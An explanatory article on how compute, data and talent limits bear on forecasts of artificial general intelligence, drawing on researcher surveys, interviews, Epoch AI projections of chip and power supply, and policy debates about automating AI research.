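# Compute, data and talent limits and forecasts of AGI in AI policy

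## What compute, data and talent are, and why they matter to forecasts of AGI

Companies need three main inputs to build artificial intelligence (AI). Compute is the computing power used to build and run AI systems, which engineers measure in arithmetic operations, chips or dollars. Data is the text, images, code and worked examples from which the systems learn. Talent includes the researchers who devise training methods, the engineers who keep computing clusters running, and the specialists who write training material. A shortage of any of these could slow progress, which matters to people forecasting how fast AI will improve or writing laws for it.

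Many of those predictions concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work. Definitions vary, and the choice of definition affects how much a shortage of compute, data or talent matters. The essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* treats AGI as a human-like learner that picks up new skills on the job without special training for each. A company with such a learner would need far less data than one that has to buy training material for every profession. Someone who counts a system as AGI once it can do the work, however it learned, should worry much more about the supply of that material. Other forecasts concern a narrower milestone, when AI could take over AI research itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) places this at the point where AI can, on its own, make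 technical improvements that at least equal those of human researchers at the same cost.

### How a frontier model is made

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Its models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Training adjusts the strengths of these connections when the model makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages that use compute, data and talent in different proportions.

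Developers and hired data workers start by gathering data from across the internet, removing duplicates and harmful material, and putting the rest into a form that a model can learn from. This can take a lot of human labour.

Researchers also use compute to train small models that compare methods, generate artificial data, and build models that are never released. This work can cost much more than the final training runs of released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about 10% of it went into the final training runs of models it released. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending in stock-market filings, the shares were about 23% and 12%. These figures cover only three companies,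 have wide error bars, and measure spending rather than operations performed. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

The next step is the main training run, called pre-training. The model works through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This takes large amounts of both data and compute. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but does not yet work well as an assistant.

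Post-training refines the base model, and a large part of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure rewards good attempts. In mathematics or coding, a program can often check the answer. In other fields, the reward may depend on human judgement, which is slower and more expensive. *Thoughts on AI progress* describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments, where an AI learns, for example, to build financial models in Excel. Talent is also a source of data, and the same piece quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge on the billions of dollars paid to doctors, PhDs and other experts for questions and sample answers.

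Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, separates the effect of reinforcement learning from that of pre-training. The paper uses pretraining loss, which measures how well the raw model compresses text and is unaffected by reinforcement learning. Lower loss is better. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reports Kaplan's figures for several OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of general ability. The later o3 had a loss of 0.902 and scored 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than any of them, 0.876, but scored only 137, so ranking these models by pretraining loss alone would have put them in the wrong order.

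Finally, people use the model, and each answer takes additional compute. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, use more per answer. The lab's own staff also run models to write code and carry out research.

### Three kinds of compute, and algorithmic efficiency

Compute has several uses, so two writers who say that "compute" is scarce may mean different things. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train one model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to IT之家. Experimental compute is used to test research ideas, outside the training of a released model. Inference compute is used to run a trained model, either for customers or for the company's own research.

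Outsiders can rarely see how a lab divides its chips among these uses. Cunningham and colleagues looked for figures on what labs spend running models for their own research and found none. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track, and includes a snapshot from inside the company.

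Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute a lab needs to reach a given level of ability. Suppose a lab needs 10^25 FLOP to train a model that passes a certain exam, and its researchers then find a method that doubles efficiency. The lab can now train a model that passes with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or use the original 10^25 FLOP to train a model that would have taken 2 × 10^25 FLOP under the old method. Ability depends on A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute, so doubling either has the same effect on ability.

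Cunningham and colleagues note that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

However, finding better methods also takes compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training improvements used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute it took to develop each one. Among the improvements that used significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. A lab that hopes to make up for a shortage of chips with better methods may therefore need chips to develop those methods.

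### What makes an input a bottleneck

A bottleneck is an input so scarce that adding more of the other inputs brings little further progress. A scarce input may not be a bottleneck if something else can replace it.

A bicycle workshop with 100 frames and 40 wheels can build 20 bicycles, and another 100 frames would not let it build more. Frames and wheels are complements because each needs the other, and here the wheels are the bottleneck. If gas runs short, a household with both a gas boiler and electric heaters can stay warm by turning up the heaters, at some extra cost, so gas and electricity are substitutes. Economists express this difference as an elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily one input replaces another. Inputs are complements when it is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

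In the exam example, algorithmic efficiency and training compute can replace each other, like gas and electricity. Researchers and experimental compute may be closer to frames and wheels, which are needed together, since a researcher with a promising idea can't test it without chips. Nobody knows how close, and Cunningham and colleagues describe an attempt to estimate how well labour and experimental compute replace each other that was inconclusive. Compute can also partly replace human-written data, because a lab can use it to generate artificial examples. This works best where a program can check whether the examples are right.

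### Limits that stop progress, slow it, or decide who takes part

"AI is limited by compute" can mean that progress will stop, that it will slow down, or that only a few companies can afford to take part. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another.

Cunningham and colleagues give a deliberately extreme formula to show what it would take for a limit to stop progress. They replace A × T with min(A, T) × T, so that better methods (A) help only as far as there is enough training compute (T) to exploit them. If A and T are both 4, ability is 16. Doubling A to 8 leaves ability at 16, while doubling T instead raises it to 32. Under this formula, a lab whose training compute stopped growing would soon stop improving, however good its methods became. There is some evidence for the formula, because improvements in methods have so far helped large training runs more than small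 ones. But that may only be because labs with ever more compute looked for methods that suited it.

Cunningham and colleagues cite long-run estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. With the lower figure for compute, the product of the two grows twelvefold a year. If training compute stopped growing, the product would still triple each year, and a year's progress at the old rate would take about two years and three months. This assumes that efficiency would keep improving at the same rate without extra chips for experiments, which Barnett's findings give some reason to doubt. The freeze is also hypothetical, since the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *AI scaling*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such trends.

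Other limits mostly determine which organizations and countries can take part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which few universities can pay. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the AI policy think tank IAPS, estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China has 15%. Latecomers can save money through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Because distillation needs a stronger model to copy, it can spread existing abilities but cannot directly advance the frontier.

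A shortage of chips at a university department is a problem for the department, but it is weak evidence about when the best-funded lab will reach AGI, because that lab has chips. The shortage would affect that date only if the researchers it shuts out would have had ideas that the frontier labs are missing.

### Why the automation of AI research matters to forecasts

Talent is the input that AI itself might supply, by automating the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that if AI systems became as good as expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one frontier developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. These AI researchers would build better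 AI systems, which would be better researchers. If this loop were strong enough, AI progress would keep speeding up even with no growth in staff or compute, and AGI could arrive much sooner than the present pace suggests.

AI has so far only partly eased the talent limit. METR, an independent evaluator, found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, but that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

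Even fully automated AI research would need compute and data. Automation would also add to the demand for compute, because automated researchers run on chips. In a July 2026 statement quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Running automated researchers would leave fewer chips for experiments, and millions of researchers would have many experiments to run. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed on whether compute would hold such a workforce back. They add other factors that could slow progress: discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, some tasks may resist automation, and a training run can take three months or more regardless of the number of researchers.

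Limited data could hold back some abilities more than others. In coding and mathematics, models can generate their own attempts and learn quickly from which ones succeed. In biology, they might have to wait for results from the physical world, which are slower and more expensive to get. Automated research could therefore produce AI that is superb at programming well before it produces AGI, meaning AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work, so a forecast of superb programming ability is not a forecast of AGI.

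### The dispute over policy

Some people want AI policy to focus on the practical constraints that researchers, companies and governments face today. They tend to favour publicly funded computing for universities and smaller firms, training and visas for skilled workers, and wider access to data. A statement about the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, carried by the news agency AAP in February 2026, calls responsible openness of models, fair access to compute and data, and international cooperation essential for India and the Global South. Supporters of this approach can cite one half of the Report's "evidence dilemma", which is that governments that act before the evidence is in risk adopting policies that do not work or cause harm.

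Others want preparation for AGI to start now, and can argue that waiting for conclusive evidence may leave societies exposed. Chan and colleagues argue that legal and institutional safeguards can take years to set up, and that a sudden acceleration in AI progress would be too fast for ordinary policymaking. They want governments to consider measures such as mandatory reports on how much AI research is done by AI, independent auditors inside some companies, and limits on how far capabilities may rise within a given period. They also suggest tools for verifying international agreements on the pace of development, and emergency plans for a loss of control over AI systems or a severe shock to the labour market.

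## What AI researchers say limits their work

In the summer of 2022, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, asked AI researchers in the United States which shortages limited their work. They ranked people and data ahead of compute, which much of the policy debate has assumed is the main constraint.

### The CSET survey

Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) describe the survey in *Resource Democratization*. They began with 27,172 authors at US institutions who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021. Because academics dominate such venues, the team added 3,894 people from industry, found through LinkedIn job titles and a list of 46 AI start-ups. 410 people completed the survey and 123 answered part of it, together less than 2% of the list. Two-thirds of those who finished worked in academia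 and 29% in industry. CSET also gathered 47 responses through personal networks and found that including them did not change the core results, but this is weak evidence that the other 98% of the list would have answered similarly.

Each respondent picked the project from the past five years that had contributed most to their field. 90% said "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" had been very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52% for "large amounts of compute" and 51% for "unique data". If the budget of their current project doubled, 52% would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers. About a fifth would first buy compute, and a similar share would first collect or clean data.

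The 90% figure is weaker evidence of a talent shortage than it looks, because it measures importance, and an input can be important without being scarce. The wording also favours talent over compute, since almost any research takes specialised skill, whereas many projects need some compute but not "large amounts" of it.

Dropped projects are a better sign of scarcity. Respondents reported how often in the past two years they had rejected, revised or abandoned a project because they lacked compute, data or available researchers. They rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute, and these differences were statistically significant. They also revised projects more often for lack of data than for lack of compute, while shortages of researchers and compute led to revisions about equally often. Lack of compute had led 76% to revise a project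 at least "sometimes", but 43% had never rejected one for that reason.

Respondents also expected compute to matter less in future. While 59% strongly agreed that it had driven the past decade's progress, more than for any other factor, 40% strongly agreed that it would drive the next decade's. The share for better algorithms was 31% for the past decade and 53% for the next.

Academics spent less money on compute than industry researchers but reported about as many GPU-hours for their most compute-intensive project, which surprised people who worry about a gap between universities and companies. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that does most AI computation, and a GPU-hour is one GPU running for an hour. This measure treats all GPUs alike, but their speeds vary. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) lists a popular desktop GPU at 70 trillion operations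 per second and a data-centre GPU at 310 trillion, so two projects with equal GPU-hours could differ fourfold in compute.

### Why the heaviest users worry most

Respondents who had used more GPU-hours on their largest project worried more about having enough compute to contribute to the field in future, and academics among the heaviest users worried most.

This matters for forecasts of AGI because frontier labs use far more compute than almost anyone in the sample. The survey's highest answer option was "more than 500,000 GPU-hours", and so few people chose it that Gelles and colleagues merged it with the bracket below. A cluster of 10,000 chips, which would be small for a frontier training run, uses 500,000 GPU-hours in about two days. Gelles and colleagues say that compute constrains progress towards more general models, but that this affects only a small minority of AI researchers. A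 survey meant to inform forecasts of AGI would need to ask that minority.

In an AIhub interview, *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), Gelles and Kinoshita suggested that so many of the others seemed content because academics without much compute had already settled into subfields and projects that do not need it. One survey respondent described doing this on purpose: "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". Low concern could therefore mean that extra compute would add little to these people's work, or that they gave up long ago on the work it would have helped most.

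### How much compute academics have

Many researchers have little hardware to work with. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) covered researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, and found that 62% had access to fewer than eight GPUs. Fifteen people, 6.6% of the participants, had access to 85.6% of all the GPUs counted.

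Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in April 2024. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud compute. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster at three out of five or lower, and some complained of waiting two or three days to use it. These results are gloomier than CSET's. Between the two surveys, ChatGPT had come out and demand for chips had grown. But Khandelwal and colleagues recruited through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth for a survey about compute, which probably attracted people who were dissatisfied with their access to it.

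Most academics ask for much less computing power than a frontier lab has. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a workshop report for the US National Science Foundation, predicts that few researchers will need hundreds of GPUs for weeks, while many will need four to eight for interactive work. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT, and surveyed 229 first authors. It found that the accepted papers used a median of four GPUs, which is consistent with the workshop report's forecast.

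Only about one paper in six stated how many GPUs it used, and where both the paper's figure and the author's own were available, 46% of authors said they had used more than the paper reported. A more serious problem is that counting GPUs in finished papers misses the studies nobody could afford to run. Hao and colleagues found that institutions with more computing throughput tended to produce more-cited work, but such institutions are also better known and better connected, so the correlation does not show that computing power caused the extra citations.

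CSET surveyed only US researchers, who are well supplied with computing resources by world standards, so its survey could not detect shortages elsewhere. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites a United Nations Development Programme finding that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has adequate computing resources.

### Felt limits and what would happen without them

People are good at reporting the limits they experience but much less reliable at predicting what would happen without them. Forecasts depend on those predictions.

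CSET's survey question about a doubled budget comes closest to showing what limits the field, but individual researchers' answers can't simply be combined into an answer for the whole field. One laboratory with twice the money can hire people away from another. If every laboratory's budget doubled at once, they would compete for the same people, and salaries might rise faster than headcount. The bottleneck would also change as laboratories grew. A professor with four GPUs and two students may want a third student, but with five students may find that there are too few GPUs.

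Some surveys have included questions about removing a limit. In a 2019 survey by Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, mentioned by Gelles and colleagues, most experts predicted that unlimited compute would speed up progress by 50% or more. The researchers did not ask the same question about data or talent, so their results cannot be used to rank the three limits. The experts' answers were also guesses, since none of them had worked with unlimited compute.

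Many academics assume that they cannot pre-train a language model. Khandelwal and colleagues tested this by timing training steps on typical university hardware and extrapolating to a full run. Their main example was Pythia-1B, a small model whose developers had used 64 GPUs for three days. Four data-centre GPUs would take 41 days to reproduce it with default settings, or 18 days with the best combination of software optimisations. The better-equipped academics in the survey could manage the 18-day run, so part of what researchers felt as a shortage of chips was a shortage of engineering know-how. But a version of the model about seven times larger would still take 170 days on the same four GPUs, and frontier models are far larger again.

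### Musser's conclusions for policy

Micah Musser, lead author of CSET's 2023 report on the survey, discussed its lessons for policymakers that year in *To promote AI effectively, policymakers must look beyond ChatGPT*, an article in the US political news outlet The Hill. The US government was then restricting exports of advanced chips to China and considering a National AI Research Resource, a shared public facility for researchers. Musser argued that policies focused on compute might achieve less than their supporters assumed. If Congress funded the national resource, Musser thought it would be a wasted opportunity just to buy hardware and repeat the language modelling that industry already did. Musser wanted support for neglected work such as AI safety, which often needed little compute and by one estimate made up 2% of AI research. Because talent was the biggest constraint for many researchers,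 Musser also called for more training and higher caps on skilled immigration. Musser concluded that policy should serve the whole field, not just "a few important but anomalous language models".

That last phrase is out of date. CSET ran its survey in June and July 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT. Hao and colleagues found that foundation models were the subject of 2% of papers accepted at eight leading conferences in 2022, 10% in 2023 and 35% in 2024, so they are no longer an anomaly. Still, only 13% of the foundation-model papers dealt with pre-training, and nearly half studied how to run existing models. Many researchers moved to language models without taking up giant training runs, so Musser's claim that most researchers do not need enormous amounts of compute may well still hold.

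The argument is weakest on export controls, which target the development of advanced AI. Whether the average American professor feels short of chips is very weak evidence of whether a Chinese company training a large model would. CSET's own report is more cautious than the article on this point. It says that restricting compute may constrain certain types of AI research and have less effect on others, so work on the most capable models could be among the types constrained.

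It is harder to tell whether more immigration would help. More than half of respondents would hire people if their budget doubled, which suggests that many of them lack money for salaries, and higher visa caps would not provide that money. CSET did not establish how many jobs were unfilled because there were too few qualified applicants. Asked which kinds of government help would be useful, respondents chose grant funding most often (325 times), ahead of compute (268), data (238) and technical staff (148). Grants have the advantage that researchers can spend them on whatever they lack.

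*Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which surveyed and interviewed experts in AI safety and ethics about research on human subjects, gives some support to Musser's point about safety research. The most direct constraints were time, funding and good participants. One interviewee had to give up a neuroscience study of how people interact with AI after losing a major grant.

### Interviews about automating AI research

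CSET's sample included few researchers from frontier labs. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) includes a larger share of them. It reports interviews with 25 of the 182 people invited, conducted in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, defined in the study as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and four had left such companies. Nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits.

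Compute came up in 11 interviews as a possible limit on AI systems that do AI research, and data came up in five. Some who named compute saw it as an engineering problem that companies could solve by building more, while others thought physical limits might rule out explosive growth. One frontier-lab scientist said that data "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you".

This ordering doesn't necessarily contradict CSET's, in which data stopped more projects than compute did, because the two studies covered different situations. CSET's respondents described their own projects, in which people do the work. Field and colleagues asked about a future in which AI does the work, where compute is a natural candidate to replace human labour as the bottleneck.

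Talent also still mattered. Fifteen interviewees distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them said the hard part is telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce any number of ideas. If they are right, the scarce talent over the next few years will be judgement about which experiments are worth running.

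Compute also came up in ten interviews as a reason a lab might keep its best research models to itself. Chips that are serving customers cannot be used for research at the same time. One former frontier-lab scientist suggested that $100,000 of compute might be worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. On this view, a shortage of chips could lead a lab to use its strongest systems to speed up its own work instead of releasing them, and outsiders might then see less progress than the lab was making.

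Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. Academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles that only conceptual breakthroughs would remove. Interviewees offered several explanations for the difference, though the interviews cannot establish which group is right. They said that lab researchers have seen earlier objections fail repeatedly, that people who believe in rapid progress tend to join labs, and that labs need to impress investors. Academics, in turn, work in a culture that rewards criticism, and one PhD student said that raising the subject of an intelligence explosion risked getting a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

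The 11-to-five split is not a reliable measurement either. Ten of the 25 participants were recruited through personal connections and recommendations, and only one author identified and labelled the themes in the transcripts. Participants who never mentioned compute may have been talking about something else. The interviews are useful for showing how people close to the work reason, including a handful at the companies that matter most to the forecasts.

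### Doubts that scaling is enough

The limit may be ideas that nobody has had yet. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society, surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). Of those who answered, 76% considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. If they are right, a lab could have all the chips and data it wanted and still fail to build AGI.

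Press coverage reported the finding imprecisely. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* said that 76% of 475 researchers doubted that scaling large language models would lead to AGI. The survey asked about all current AI approaches, so the doubt is broader than the article suggests. The 76% is also probably a share of fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which of the report's themes to answer questions on. About 55% chose reasoning, 36% chose *AI Perception vs. Reality* and 31% chose AI with a physical body. If the AGI theme drew a share in that range, the 76% is a share of some 150 to 260 people who were interested enough in AGI to answer.

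The respondents' backgrounds also matter. Two-thirds of all respondents worked mainly in academia, where Field and colleagues found more scepticism, and only 19% worked mainly in corporate research. Among those who answered on reasoning, 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they manipulate explicit rules and logic instead of learning patterns from data. People with that view would naturally doubt that scaling up current methods will be enough.

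Even taken at face value, the result is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. AAAI published it in March 2025, so "current AI approaches" means those of early 2025 or before, and labs often change their methods. A researcher could believe, without contradiction, that scaling alone will not produce AGI and that someone will find the missing method within two years.

Researchers' forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. In October 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar 2022 survey. On the nearly identical question of when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, they gave a 50% chance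 by 2116.

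## How fast the supply of computing power is growing

Outsiders can measure the supply of compute using companies' reports of chip sales and power contracts and satellite photos of their building sites, which is more direct than asking researchers whether they have enough. In 2024, Epoch AI used records of this kind to estimate that the largest training run technically possible by 2030 would use about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly 10,000 times the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. To reach that size, the largest training runs would have to keep growing about fourfold a year for the rest of the decade.

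### How Epoch derived the limits

Epoch estimated the largest training run that power, chips, data and latency would each allow. The estimate for data was the least precise, ranging from 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP.

The power estimate began with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained in 2024 with about 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip needs about 1,700 watts, counting cooling and supporting equipment, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. But Epoch expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, lower-precision arithmetic to double efficiency again, and training runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or around 6 gigawatts. Aluminium smelters, which are among the industrial sites that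 use the most power today, use about 1 gigawatt.

Epoch then estimated how much power a single company could get. US data centres had a capacity of about 40 gigawatts, which would reach 90 by 2030 if it grew 15% a year. Other computing would take about 60, leaving 30 for AI. If the best-supplied company had a third of that and put 80% of its share into one training run, it could use about 8 gigawatts, slightly more than the run needs. But Epoch's full range was 2 to 45 gigawatts. The company would have to link data centres in several places, because Epoch expected a single campus to reach only 1 to 5 gigawatts.

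The training run would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100 chip at peak speed. If one lab could get at most a fifth of world supply, that supply would have to be about 100 million. Epoch expected output of AI chips to grow by 30% to 100% a year and judged that there would probably be enough for the run. It estimated that chip supply would allow a run of between 10^29 and 5 × 10^30 FLOP.

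Latency is the unavoidable delay in each step of a calculation. A model learns from its data in batches, and one batch has to finish before the next can start. Within a batch, the calculation goes through the model's layers in order, forwards and then backwards. That takes eight matrix multiplications per layer, each with a delay of at least 13.7 microseconds on the hardware Epoch examined, or about 110 microseconds per layer. Buying more chips does not shorten this delay. Larger batches mean fewer steps, but beyond a certain size they add little to what the model learns. Allowing for delays between servers, and for batches that grow with the model, Epoch estimated that latency limits a training run to 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 FLOP, well above the runs it was considering.

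Epoch therefore expected power to run short first and chips second. It estimated what would be feasible and left open whether any company would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

### The projection against measurements from 2026

Chip supply is well ahead of what the projection required. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the world's stock had tripled in a year. Even if the stock grew only 2.5-fold a year from then on, it would reach 125 million by the end of 2027, passing 100 million more than two years earlier than projected.

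Growth has slowed since the rush that followed ChatGPT's release. The computing power of newly sold chips rose about sixfold in 2023 and has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

Power has also grown faster than Epoch's central estimate. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier, and its internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. Epoch projected in 2024 that the best-supplied US company would have about 10 gigawatts in 2030. OpenAI may miss its forecast, since big construction projects are often late, but with a delay of a year or two it would still reach that level before 2030.

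Individual data centres are growing quickly too. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest one has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. It rose from about 80,000 H100-equivalents at a Google site in Nebraska to about 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus in May 2026. This trend rests on ten observations, and when Epoch added random errors to them, most of the resulting growth rates fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year. After Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI site of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, Epoch expects no much larger site until late 2027, when two sites of around 3.5 million should bring the record back to trend. At 3.3-fold a year, a single site would then reach the 20 million needed for the 2030 run in about mid-2029, though its owner might split it between several jobs instead of using it for one training run.

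It is less clear that labs are using the extra compute for giant training runs. The largest run known to Epoch AI trained Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Fourfold yearly growth from Llama 3.1 would have given only 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP by July 2025, when Grok 4 came out, so Grok 4 was above that trend. The same trend gives about 10^27 FLOP by December 2026, but Epoch lists no run that large. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has written that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. A lab may have done a larger run in secret, since labs now disclose little about training, but they have also had other uses for their chips.

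### What the leading labs have and how they use it

Epoch estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20% to 30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The share was probably still under half if the AI divisions of Google and Meta are included. Much of the rest goes to smaller AI companies and to systems that recommend videos and advertisements.

| Lab | Compute at end of 2025, in H100-equivalents | Growth |
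|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | Spending up about 3-fold a year, computing power about 4-fold |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | Spending up about 4-fold a year |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | No estimate of yearly spending growth |
| Google DeepMind | 1 to 2.5 million | Unknown |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Probably less than OpenAI | Unknown |

These figures vary in quality. OpenAI published its power capacity, which converts fairly easily into chips. One of the main sources for Anthropic is a memo by its rival OpenAI, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Google and Meta do not disclose how much of their hardware goes to their frontier labs, which is why Epoch AI's range for DeepMind is wide. The figures also exclude the chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to run Anthropic's and OpenAI's models for their own cloud customers. The labs may be unable to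 move those chips to research, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* points out. Including them would add roughly a quarter to each lab's total.

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI spent about $16 billion in 2025 and planned to spend $50 billion in 2026.

A large part of this money has gone to research. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on serving customers, according to Epoch AI's reading of figures reported by The Information, a technology news site. Final training runs take a small share of research compute spending, about 10% at OpenAI in 2024. In the accounts of two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu found only weak signs that companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments, as they might because they can copy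 what works. Z.ai's share for final runs was close to OpenAI's, while MiniMax's was higher. MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its video models, whose training compute is hard to estimate.

This split matters for the 2030 projection, which assumed that a company could put 80% of its AI capacity into one run. Both figures can be right, since a lab might use most of its chips for a few months and still spend only a tenth of its research budget on final runs over the year. But a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would interrupt a lot of other research, which is a reason to expect actual runs to stay below the largest feasible size.

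### When the labs would run out of room to grow

The leading labs have been able to grow faster than the chip industry because they started with a small share of its output. Suppose three labs hold 25% of the world's AI compute and their compute grows fourfold a year. If the world total grows 2.5-fold a year, their share rises by a factor of 1.6 (4 ÷ 2.5) each year and reaches 100% after about three years. If the world total grows 3.3-fold a year, their share rises by a factor of only 1.21 each year and reaches 100% after about seven years.

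Much of the gap between three years and seven comes from mixing two measurements. The 2.5-fold figure is growth in new sales, while the 3.3-fold figure, which Cunningham and colleagues take from Epoch, is growth in the total stock of chips. The stock has grown faster than sales because the surge of 2023 started from very little. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock will slow towards that rate, so seven years is probably too long.

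The fourfold figure for the labs has a similar problem, because it describes computing power for OpenAI but dollars for Anthropic. A dollar has typically bought about 30% more computing power each year, so a threefold rise in spending over a year buys about four times as much compute. In 2026, however, hourly chip rental prices rose by about 30%, so labs that rented at the new prices got less computing power per dollar. The starting share is also uncertain, because chips take time to install. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, but only 12 million if it takes six.

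Epoch's illustration assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's installed computing power, and that their total quadruples each year while the world's triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

After that, the labs could keep growing fourfold only if the whole industry did. Epoch calculates that this would require investment in chips and data centres to more than double every year, even with better chips. Investment would rise from about $1 trillion in 2027 to over $8 trillion in 2030, which Epoch considers feasible only if AI has by then greatly accelerated economic growth. Epoch doesn't expect progress to stop abruptly, since even flat spending would keep adding chips for years and the chips would keep improving.

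### Memory, packaging and the grid

Money alone cannot quickly produce more chips, because only a few factories make the parts. An AI chip combines a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory that feed it data very quickly. Advanced packaging joins the two on a thin layer of silicon wiring. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when four chip designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used nearly all of the packaging capacity at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. After TSMC expanded that capacity, memory became the bottleneck.

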